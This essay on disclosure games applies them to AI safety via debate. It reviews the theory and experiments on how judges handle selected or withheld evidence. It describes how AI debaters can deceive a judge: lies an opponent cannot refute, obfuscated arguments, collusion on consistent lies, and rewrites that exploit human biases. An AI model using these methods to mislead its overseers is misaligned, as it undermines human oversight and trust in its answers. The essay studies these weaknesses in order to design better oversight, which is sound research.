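To test Milgrom and Roberts's argument directly, experimenters would give two opposed senders verifiable evidence of the same fact and see whether a naive receiver ends up believing the truth. They have come close by studying sellers who cannot lie but have separate products, and senders who know the same fact but can lie about it.

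In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) had 173 people at the University of Nottingham play 30 rounds of the five-state game without feedback. In the baseline, each receiver faced one sender. In the competitive version, she faced two, and each could report or hide his own number. She guessed both numbers and chose the sender she preferred. That sender had a 75% chance of being the one who earned money that round, and the other had a 25% chance.

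| | One sender | Two rival senders |
|---|---|---|
| Senders with a 2 who reported | 25% | 41% |
| Senders with a 3 who reported | 71% | 85% |
| Senders with a 4 who reported | 91% | 98% |
| Average hidden number | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.29 | 2.23 |

When only one of the two senders reported a number, receivers preferred that sender 97% of the time. A sender could therefore attract receivers by disclosing, even though many of them would have guessed a higher number if he had stayed silent.

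Receivers didn't become more skeptical. Their guesses after silence hardly changed, and because senders now hid lower numbers, the average overestimate grew from 0.44 to 0.62. They also didn't guess lower when they saw one sender's silence next to the other's report. They still earned more than in the baseline, mainly because they saw more numbers and had to guess less often. Part of the gain came from being able to avoid silent senders, and without that advantage the improvement was only marginally significant.

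In the experiment in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025), sellers often chose which evidence to report, and buyers bid for the products. Competition again led sellers to disclose more, but buyers did not benefit because it also made them more naive.

Penczynski and his co-authors traced the change to how they described the situation. They repeatedly found that merely calling it competitive made buyers less skeptical, perhaps because the buyers felt safer, much as drivers may take more risks when they wear a seat belt. This suggests that a firm could make its customers less skeptical by emphasizing how many competitors it has.

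Sheth suggests that buyers did worse in the auction experiment because their task was harder. They had to correct for selected evidence when they bid, whereas her receivers could copy any number they saw. Both explanations may be right, but Sheth's implies that competition helps naive receivers most when the evidence is easy to interpret.

Neither experiment tests the proof, which relies on opponents disclosing each other's bad news. Competition for customers gives each sender a reason to disclose his own good or middling news, but a seller with a 5 cannot reveal that his silent rival has a 1. In Sheth's experiment, senders with a 1 reported it only 9% of the time under competition and left receivers to guess, whereas an opponent like the tenant in the tribunal would have reported every 1.

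### Experiments with senders who know the same fact

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, gave two opposed senders the same information but let them lie at a cost. They recruited 192 students at the University of Trento to play 30 rounds with feedback. Both senders saw a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and the receiver guessed whether it was positive or negative. One sender earned 800 more points if she guessed positive, and the other if she guessed negative.

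Each sender could report any number in the range but lost about 8 points for every unit between his report and the true number. For example, if the number was −10, the first sender could report 20, lose 250 points, and still gain overall if the receiver believed him. Only that sender could report in one version of the experiment, while both could in the other.

Receivers guessed wrong 27.8% of the time with one sender and 26.0% with two, so competition did not reliably improve their decisions. The share of reports that were exactly true fell from 56.5% with one sender to 49.2% with two. Total spending on false reports roughly doubled with two senders, which left the three players worse off as a group.

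Receivers almost always followed the two senders when they agreed on the sign, but chose each color about half the time when the senders disagreed. Albertazzi and colleagues interpret this even split as evidence that receivers disregarded conflicting reports. But the correct answer was also positive about half the time, so receivers who carefully compared the two numbers could have produced the same overall split.

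The second sender may have helped so little because he could not prove anything. If the first sender reports 20 and the second reports −10, the truth might be either number or neither, and the receiver has no document to settle it. In the tribunal, the party whom the truth favors has evidence that the other cannot match.

Competition also had less deception to correct than theory allows. In the one-sender equilibrium that is worst for the receiver, she would guess wrong about 47% of the time, compared with about 38% in the equilibrium that Albertazzi and his co-authors use to describe two competing senders. Real receivers were wrong much less than 47% of the time with a single sender, who often told the truth when a lie would have been more advantageous. They still did much worse than in the best equilibria, in which the receiver never makes a mistake, with or without competition.

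According to the same paper's review, earlier experiments in which senders could lie without penalty gave mixed results. In 2019, Battaglini and colleagues, and separately Minozzi and Woon, found that adding a second expert did not lead to better-informed decisions when the experts reported on a single quantity. Lai and colleagues found in 2015 that two senders conveyed more information than one when the state had several dimensions. In a 2016 experiment by Minozzi and Woon, two senders reported simultaneously to a receiver who didn't know their biases, and the outcome came close to full revelation.

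The theory of costly lies helps connect these experiments to Milgrom and Roberts's result. Sanesi and Vaccari find that adding an opposed sender helps the receiver if lying is costly enough for the new sender. As his cost of lying rises, the errors he causes disappear, but he still limits what the first sender can get away with. The extreme case is evidence that nobody can forge, which makes lying impossible.

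Whether adding an opposed sender helps the receiver depends on how skeptical she already is and how easily the new sender can lie. A receiver who is skeptical enough can learn almost everything from one biased sender, and a second sender who can also mislead her may leave her worse off.

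## The argument that AI debate rewards honesty, read as a disclosure game

The developers of an AI debate build both senders and decide what to reward them for, unlike a rent tribunal, which has to work with whichever landlord and tenant appear before it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two systems state their answers and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training makes each system better at winning. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use a system's answer directly.

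One of their examples is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but she can assess each point once someone raises it.

Irving and colleagues base AI debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say it is an empirical question whether this is true in a particular setting. If the claim is true, they hope that in every equilibrium both systems try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

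### The premises of the honesty argument

Suppose Alice gives a false answer. Bob can find a flaw in it and has time to point it out, and the judge recognizes that he is right, so Bob wins. Alice would have done better with a true answer, which Bob could not have refuted. Training should therefore push both systems toward honesty.

Each step has a counterpart in the result of Milgrom and Roberts on opposed senders.

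| Honesty argument | Result on opposed senders |
|---|---|
| One debater's win is the other's loss | The senders' interests are opposed |
| The opponent can find the flaw in a false answer | The opposed sender has the evidence |
| The opponent can show the flaw within the debate's limits | A sender can prove the state at no cost |
| Debaters cannot fake the material they reveal | Messages are verifiable |
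| The judge recognizes a successful refutation | The receiver decides correctly once she sees the proof |
| Training brings both debaters close to their best play | The senders play an equilibrium |

Developers can give the debaters opposing rewards. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems when both seem honest, but the systems could then collude on lies that sound consistent. Developers can also match the debaters' strength by training a model against a copy of itself. If Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies that he couldn't refute, just as a landlord can hide a flat's condition from a tribunal when the tenant has no surveyor's report.

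Whether the judge can verify a claim depends on the question. A debater can show the judge a passage from a long document or a small part of a huge image. But nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

The premise about the judge is less secure, because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and his co-authors suggest using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or training them. The last premise could also fail if both systems learn to be honest, lose the ability to refute lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a system that starts lying again.

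The honesty argument would, in one respect, establish more than the result on opposed senders. A landlord always wants a high rent, but a debater can choose which answer to defend, and both debaters can choose the same one. If the argument works, the judge reaches the right decision, and the systems also have no reason to choose a false answer.

The remaining premise is that a debate allows enough time for the opponent to refute a false answer, and for a debater to defend a true one that the opponent disputes. Time was not a problem in the tribunal, where a one-page report settled every dispute.

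### Feature debate and its naive judge

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study these limits in a simplified game they call feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question is the value of f, a function of the features that also lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

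Both debaters know every feature of the world. They announce answers a₁ and a₂, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The judge can check only one feature per debate, but the opponent can tell her which one to check, so a debater gains nothing by lying about a feature. Kovařík and Carey therefore consider only true statements about features, which makes every statement a verifiable message.

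After the last turn, the judge forms the belief

f̂ = E[f | the revealed features have the values shown]

and gives the first debater a score of |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|. The second debater gets the negative of this score. Each debater thus gains when the judge's belief ends up closer to his own answer than to his opponent's.

The judge in this game is a naive receiver, who updates exactly as if the features had been revealed at random. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge in a footnote that her rule does not account for the fact that debaters choose features strategically.

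The game builds on an experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge could not see. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize digits from randomly chosen pixels, so it too treated selected evidence as if it were random.

The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images, even though it lost an image if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Having opposing debaters choose the pixels thus made up for much of what a naive judge would otherwise miss.

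The liar had to name his digit in advance. When he could adapt his story during the debate, the honest debater's success fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and his co-authors suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. Under that rule, an honest debater could not rule out an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright.

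Kovařík and Carey prove that feature debate leads to the truth if the answer depends on at most N features, where N is the number each debater can reveal. Either debater can then reveal all the relevant features, whatever the other does, so the judge's belief equals the true answer and a false answer loses. This is the same proof as for opposed senders, with a limit on evidence added.

With N + 1 relevant features, the guarantee fails. The error can reach 1, the largest possible error, and for some questions it averages 1/2. One missing feature can do this much harm because neither debater has to help the other. A debater who wants the judge to remain uncertain can spend all his turns on irrelevant features.

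A dishonest debater can also use up his opponent's turns. Suppose he reveals a rare problem that would make the answer "no" unless an equally rare fix is present. The judge's belief in "yes" drops to 0 and stays there until the honest debater spends a turn revealing the fix. If the fix has several parts, the honest debater needs several turns to answer one misleading argument.

### An unfair question

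Kovařík and Carey call a question unfair if one side needs much more evidence than the other. Suppose the claim is that ten yes/no features are all true, and each side may reveal three. Each feature is true with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the judge initially gives the claim a probability of 1/1,024. In fact, all ten are true.

The debater who defends the claim reveals three true features. Her opponent has no false feature to reveal, so he uses his turns on irrelevant ones. The naive judge knows that three features are true and gives each of the other seven a probability of 1/2, so she gives the claim a probability of 1/128, or about 0.8%.

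The debaters can foresee this. Answering 1, the truth, loses to answering 1/128, so both answer 1/128, and the debate ends almost as far from the truth as possible.

In this example, the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie holds for one kind of lie but not another. If a debater falsely says that all ten features are true, the honest opponent wins by showing one false feature. If a debater falsely says that at least one feature is false, the honest opponent loses, because refuting the lie requires showing all ten.

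Kovařík and Carey suggest that a result that changes a lot when the debaters swap turns is a warning sign of a bad debate. The ten-feature debate would pass this test, because the judge ends at 1/128 whoever speaks last.

### What a skeptical judge would conclude

Kovařík and Carey don't analyze a judge who draws conclusions from what the debaters left out. The calculations in the rest of this subsection extend their ten-feature example to such a judge and are not in their paper.

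A skeptical judge asks why the opponent revealed only irrelevant features. A single false feature would have won him the debate, so he would have revealed one if there were any. She concludes with certainty that all ten are true. If the claim were false, the opponent would reveal a false feature, and she would correctly reject the claim.

The judge can be certain that an unchallenged claim is true only if the opponent never misses a false feature. Suppose that when a claim is false, opponents find and reveal a false feature only 99% of the time. The judge then needs to know how likely the claim was to be true before she considered the opponent's silence, and how much that silence should change her estimate.

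To find the odds before she considers the silence, she has to allow for the defender having chosen which three true features to show. The defender could have done this in any of the 968 equally likely worlds with at least three true features, and all ten are true in only one of them. The odds that all ten are true are therefore 1 to 967.

For the second, an opponent always finds nothing if the claim is true and has a 1% chance of finding nothing if it is false. Silence therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 100, to 100:967, which raises the judge's belief to only about 9%.

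| How the judge reads the debate | Belief that all ten are true |
|---|---|
| Takes the three features at face value and ignores silence | 0.8% |
| Takes the three features at face value, but allows for silence | 44% |
| Allows for both selection and silence | 9% |
| Assumes that opponents never miss a flaw | 100% |

In debates like this one, where the defender reveals three true features and the opponent finds nothing, the claim is false about 91% of the time. A judge who assumes perfect opponents would be certain every time that the claim is true. It is more likely true than false only if opponents miss fewer than about one false claim in a thousand. This resembles the case of senders who may have no evidence, where a small doubt about the sender also changed what a receiver could infer from silence.

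The 9% figure also depends on how rare true claims are and on how opponents fail. If half of such claims were true instead of one in 1,024, the same opponent's silence would raise the judge's belief to about 99%. If opponents overlook each false feature independently 1% of the time, they will almost never miss all the flaws in a claim that has several, and the judge's belief rises to about 91% even from the original prior. The danger comes from opponents who occasionally miss every flaw at once, for example because both debaters share a blind spot.

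### Rules that a judge announces in advance

A judge can avoid some of this reasoning by committing to a rule before the debate. In the ten-feature case, she could announce that the claim wins unless the opponent reveals a false feature. The rule gives the right result as long as the opponent reveals a false feature whenever there is one, and the judge doesn't have to estimate how common true claims are.

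Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, show how such a rule can also correct for selection. In their example, a politician asks two economists whether raising the minimum wage helps productivity. One has 32 historical cases on her side, and the other has 8. The politician always sees four cases from each because she only has time to check that many.

Suppose the judge ranks all possible sets of four cases at random beforehand and promises to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 cases can choose among 35,960 sets, while her rival, with 8 cases, can choose among 70. The economist with more cases therefore wins about 99.8% of the time, although the ranking has nothing to do with wages. The rule rewards her for having more cases to choose from, which the judge could not tell from the four cases alone.

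Such a ranking would have to cover about 65 million sets in this example. Finding good rules is also hard in general. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### A parity question

The ranking rule works because the economist who is right has more evidence. It does not help when both sides can show the same amount of evidence no matter who is right.

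Suppose the question is whether the number of true features is even. Changing any one relevant feature reverses the answer. In Kovařík and Carey's version, each feature is again equally likely to be true or false, so the judge gives "yes" a probability of 1/2 until she has seen all of them.

With three turns each, the debaters could together reveal all four to six relevant features, but neither has to. A skeptical judge can force them to by assigning each debater some of the features and ruling against anyone who doesn't reveal his share. The debater who is right will reveal his, and his opponent loses whether he reveals the rest or refuses.

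When seven features are relevant, which is more than 2N, at least one always stays hidden. Changing that feature would change the right answer, but both debaters could still show the judge the same things. Skepticism cannot help, because the debater who is wrong isn't withholding anything it had room to show.

Even if the judge draws inferences from which features the debaters choose, she can't always tell apart two worlds that differ in a single feature, at least if each debater picks his three features at once. Seven features give 128 possible worlds and 448 such pairs. To tell the worlds in a pair apart, the judge needs the winner in at least one of them to reveal the feature that differs. Each world's winner reveals only three features, so the winners can cover at most 128 × 3 = 384 pairs. With six features, there are 192 pairs, and the winners can cover all of them.

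### Claims about many features at once

Debaters can settle the parity question if they can make claims about groups of features as well as single ones. Suppose there are 1,024 relevant features, and Alice claims that an even number of them are true. She must then say whether the number of true features in each half of the list is even or odd, and her two answers must be consistent with her overall claim. If the overall claim is false, at least one of these answers is false too. Bob names the half where her answer is false, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after ten splits they disagree about a single feature, which the judge can check.

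Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers in a huge range. They show that, in principle, a judge with limited computing power can settle any question in the class PSPACE this way. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a problem with n bits of input, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits of the debate proportional to the logarithm of n.

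The parity failure therefore comes from feature debate's narrow language, not from debate in general. Kovařík and Carey call high-level claims critical to the method's success. But these claims are not verifiable messages, since Alice can say "even" when the true answer is "odd". The judge can rely on them only because Bob can trace a false claim to something the judge can check.

The judge therefore has to draw a conclusion when Bob doesn't object. In another game Irving and colleagues describe, Alice and Bob argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal only one pixel. If Alice claims that a pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can win by revealing it. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge should take this as an admission that Alice is right. The tribunal in the rent example didn't have to make such an inference.

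### Lies that nobody can locate

Bob also has to know which half of the list contains the lie. This is easy if he can see every feature, but it can be impossible when the sub-claims are themselves hard problems. Beth Barnes described this difficulty, now called the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020.

Her example is a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Both systems can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which, so his best option is to guess. Alice's lie takes little computation, but refuting it requires a computation that neither of them can do. In the terms of a disclosure game, Bob knows the state but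 lacks the evidence to prove it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem with a protocol in which the honest side can always win with a reasonable amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge checks only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. But the protocol works only if the debaters can write out the complete argument in a form that people could in principle check line by line.

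### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, a newer protocol dropped that requirement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version, which corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. A debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
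2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the last two steps with that sub-claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to decide.

Alice earns points if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. After that, she gains only by correctly predicting the direction of his errors. The protocol compares his estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its parts imply, and his last estimate with the judge's decision.

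Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Her confusing argument earns her nothing on average, because she can't locate the flaw either.

Brown-Cohen et al. prove that Bob, using somewhat more computing than Alice, can always find probabilities that she can't reliably improve on. The computing he needs grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round, so a round can't have many.

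The protocol has trouble with true claims that depend on every detail. Take the claim that all ten features are true, and suppose Bob is the dishonest one. He says that exactly one feature is false but that he can't tell which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. This rejects the whole claim, although each of his ten numbers is off by only 0.1. To penalize such small errors more heavily, the protocol raises the stakes by a factor of ρ each round. This protects Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that shifting the probability of every sub-claim by at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

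An argument with ten essential parts is stable only if ρ is at least 10. If a true claim has no argument that is stable enough, Alice may be unable to win when she defends it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this makes debate less useful but not less safe, since an unstable argument gives a dishonest Alice no advantage on average.

The paper also shows that if the systems can find stable arguments and answer their sub-claims on nearly all questions, Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly in equilibrium. However, this is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds. Bob's honest strategy has to fit Alice's, so the paper recommends updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so a single debate may still reach the wrong answer.

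### A protocol based on sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. This holds for every question, not just on average. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob may object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim at random for Alice to split and defend, and the process repeats until the judge checks a single simple sub-claim.

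Li and his co-authors measure how sensitive an argument is by looking for sensitive blocks, which are sets of sub-claims that would reverse the conclusion if they all switched between true and false. They give each sub-claim a weight so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1 and the sum of all weights is as small as possible. This smallest sum is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which is mathematically the same as the ρ of a stable argument.

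Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of her wrong answers, even if he doesn't know which answers are wrong.

For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 research papers are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 statements must be wrong, and Bob will find one about a quarter of the time by picking at random, so the sensitivity is about 4. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and the sensitivity is 50. The claim that ten features are all true has a sensitivity of 10, so random checks are no better than checking all ten.

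With d rounds of splitting, Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that bound is 1 in 64. The full argument has nearly a million sub-claims, but about 190 repetitions of the debate would raise the chance of catching a false answer to 95%. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, so she never gains by lying, though a single debate may miss a false answer 63 times out of 64.

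The parity question shows the drawback of this protection. When Bob can tell which half of 1,024 features contains the lie, one ten-round debate is enough to catch it. If he has to guess, each split has a sensitivity of 2, and his chance of reaching the lie may be as low as 1 in 1,024. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same kind of argument if it uses human judgment only to answer individual questions.

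### What the judge still has to do

Neither protocol requires the judge to interpret silence or selected evidence. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to give a probability for every sub-claim, so he can't stay silent about any of them. In the sensitivity protocol, Alice has to commit to her answers before a sub-claim is chosen at random for the judge to check. A buyer gets the same protection when she chooses which tests to see before the seller knows the results.

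The judge still has to decide the last sub-claim correctly. The sensitivity protocol also needs a rule, accepted by everyone in advance, for combining sub-claims, such as a majority of published papers, and people must be able to verify that the sub-claims settle the larger claim. This is easy for a list of features but harder for a legal or moral question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true claims to show and how to frame them.

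Both proofs assume that human judges always answer these small questions correctly. Real judges make mistakes, and repeating the debate helps only if the mistakes are random. If most people share a false belief about some kind of sub-claim, an honest debater will keep losing whenever the debate ends on one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic errors among the problems future protocols need to solve.

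## How human and AI judges treat selected or missing evidence

Protocols in which the judge doesn't have to interpret a debater's silence are still mostly theoretical. In most debates that researchers have run, the judge reads what both sides wrote and picks a winner, and she can misjudge the evidence in three ways. Suppose the debaters have read a story that she has not, and they disagree about whether the captain sabotaged his own ship.

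A judge may misread a passage, for example by taking the captain's joke about sinking the ship as a confession. An opponent can correct this mistake if he can quote something that shows it was a joke, such as the crew's laughter. But quotations won't help if the judge believes whoever writes more or sounds more expert.

The judge may ignore the fact that the accuser chose which passages to quote. If the accuser quotes three angry outbursts, she may conclude that the captain is an angry man, although he is calm on every other page. The opponent can remove this slant by quoting calmer scenes, as the rival did by showing the seller's worst test results, but the judge still sees only a few passages out of hundreds.

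The judge may also ignore the accuser's silence. If the accuser never mentions where the captain was when the engine failed, the judge should wonder why. If the story says the captain was asleep in his cabin, the opponent can quote that passage. But if the story has no evidence either way, the opponent can only say that no passage puts the captain near the engine, and the judge has to infer that he is right from the accuser's failure to produce one.

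### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates of this kind about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo argued for different answers over three rounds, with a 900-word limit on the whole transcript. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly. For comparison, the researchers also tested "consultancy", in which a single model argued for one answer and answered questions along the way. The answer it argued for was wrong about half the time.

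| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposed debaters | 88% | 76% |

With two possible answers, guessing would give 50%. An AI judge that could read the story itself was right 92.5% of the time.

Khan and colleagues then studied all 161 wrong verdicts by human judges, who had erred in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. These advisers quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that disproved it. Judges often asked for contrary evidence and got none, and then found it very hard to tell whether the adviser was hiding something. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier study with human debaters, traced 52% of consultancy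 mistakes to the same problem.

Evidence that the adviser kept back contributed to a wrong verdict in about 16% of consultancies. The nearest equivalent in debates is a debater with the right answer who chose his quotations badly, often missing one that would have settled the matter, which contributed to a wrong verdict in about 8% of debates. Judges reached a wrong verdict because they misread the transcript or overlooked key evidence in it in about 2% of consultancies and 3% of debates. By this rough comparison, having an opponent about halved the errors due to missing evidence but did not reduce those due to careless reading, although the figures for careless reading rest on few cases.

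The arguments around the quotations reduced AI judges' accuracy more than the choice of quotations did. The judges were most accurate when debaters could only show quotations, less accurate when debaters could also argue, and least accurate when debaters could only argue. They also sometimes believed quotations that the program had failed to verify, despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

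*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, using only AI judges. When the debaters had an article that the judges couldn't see, judges were more accurate with debate than without help, but not more accurate than judges who could read the article. In tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, debate gave little or no advantage.

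Kenton and his co-authors also let a lone adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges believed it equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, judges rejected its wrong answers much more often and accepted its right ones slightly less often.

Later work on stories hidden from the judge has made modest progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an experiment in which training a model to debate copies of itself raised judges' accuracy on QuALITY by about 4%. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the strength of judges and debaters on QuALITY and other tests, and in some of them found signs that a capable judge can remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters. It assumed that the debaters would oppose each other rather than cooperate to deceive the judge.

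### Human judges in newer debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about four detective stories they hadn't read. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Neither could invent facts, but each opened with facts that favored its own side.

In some debates, Liu and his co-authors rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They added jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or repositioned information to anchor the judge's later impressions. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether it was right or wrong. The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, though none was statistically significant on its own.

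This is weaker evidence against debate than it may seem, because when one side's speech was rewritten to include a fallacy, the opponent's unchanged speeches still answered the original, sounder argument. The experiment therefore shows that having an opponent isn't enough to keep a judge from misreading, but it didn't test whether an opponent who pointed out the fallacy would protect the judge. Liu and his co-authors also kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI model.

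Judges did little better than chance overall. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but the order was fixed for each story, so two of the stories may have been harder than the others. All four were probably hard, since the innocent suspect was the one whom readers of the full story had suspected most.

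Debate has also helped people judge claims in experiments where no text was hidden from them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technical developments and recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while a lone adviser left it at about 50%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a lone adviser who contradicted the judges' initial beliefs lowered it from 62.8% to 58.7%.

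None of these newer results comes close to the 88% that human judges reached with verified quotations. The quotations may not be the reason, because the questions, debaters and judges also differed. But Khan and his co-authors doubt that their result would hold without verified quotations, because a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story.

### AI judges who can see the question and the answer

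In recent experiments, debate helped AI judges less than it helped human judges. Carro and her co-authors tested five commercial models as judges without assigning them any prior beliefs. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while three models barely changed or made gains that were not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this drop was not significant either. The models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate than the human judges did.

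In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge with access to the problem and the solution decided whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings, mainly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions.

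In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and after reading the critique, the judge checked the solution far less often and merely summarized the disagreement. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. They also found that a single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

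### Language models as receivers

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a game. The prosecution's goal is a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the goal of the court, played by a language model, is to reach the right verdict. Evidence arrives in three rounds, with the most incriminating items first in one version and last in the other.

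Large models came fairly close to Bayesian updating without being told how to update their beliefs. Stronger evidence changed their beliefs more, and the order of the evidence made only a limited difference. For trials in which the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, Cheng and his co-authors calculated approximately what a Bayesian would believe. Large models' stated beliefs correlated moderately with those estimates, and small models did worse.

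But every item was eventually shown, because the prosecution could delay evidence that favored the defendant but couldn't withhold it. The study therefore tests how models interpret the evidence they see, not what they infer when evidence is withheld. A model could pass this test and still be a naive receiver, like the buyer who applied Bayes' rule to a seller's three best test results as if they were a random sample.

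No published experiment appears to have had a language model play the receiver in a disclosure game and guess the state after the sender says nothing. The nearest studies test parts of this task.

Judging missing evidence depends partly on noticing that it is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are bad at identifying text removed from a document, but do much better when a placeholder marks each gap. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in AI judges of medical notes. The judge read the transcript of a consultation and a note about it, which was either complete and correct or had one error. Judges scored notes with an added or altered fact below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, depending on how the judge was set up. They scored notes with a missing fact below the correct version only 50% to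 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

These judges had the full transcript and didn't have to think about anyone's motives. A debate judge who can't see the source has a harder task. People may be better at catching omissions, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught them about as often as objective errors.

Another part is discounting what an interested party says. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six recent models could avoid scams, computer viruses and unsafe code while another model advised them. When the adviser tried to mislead them, their success rate fell by about 41 percentage points on average. Yet when asked to rate the recommended actions, the models gave harmful ones negative scores on average, so they could recognize bad advice but often followed it anyway. Unlike senders in a disclosure game,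 these advisers could lie.

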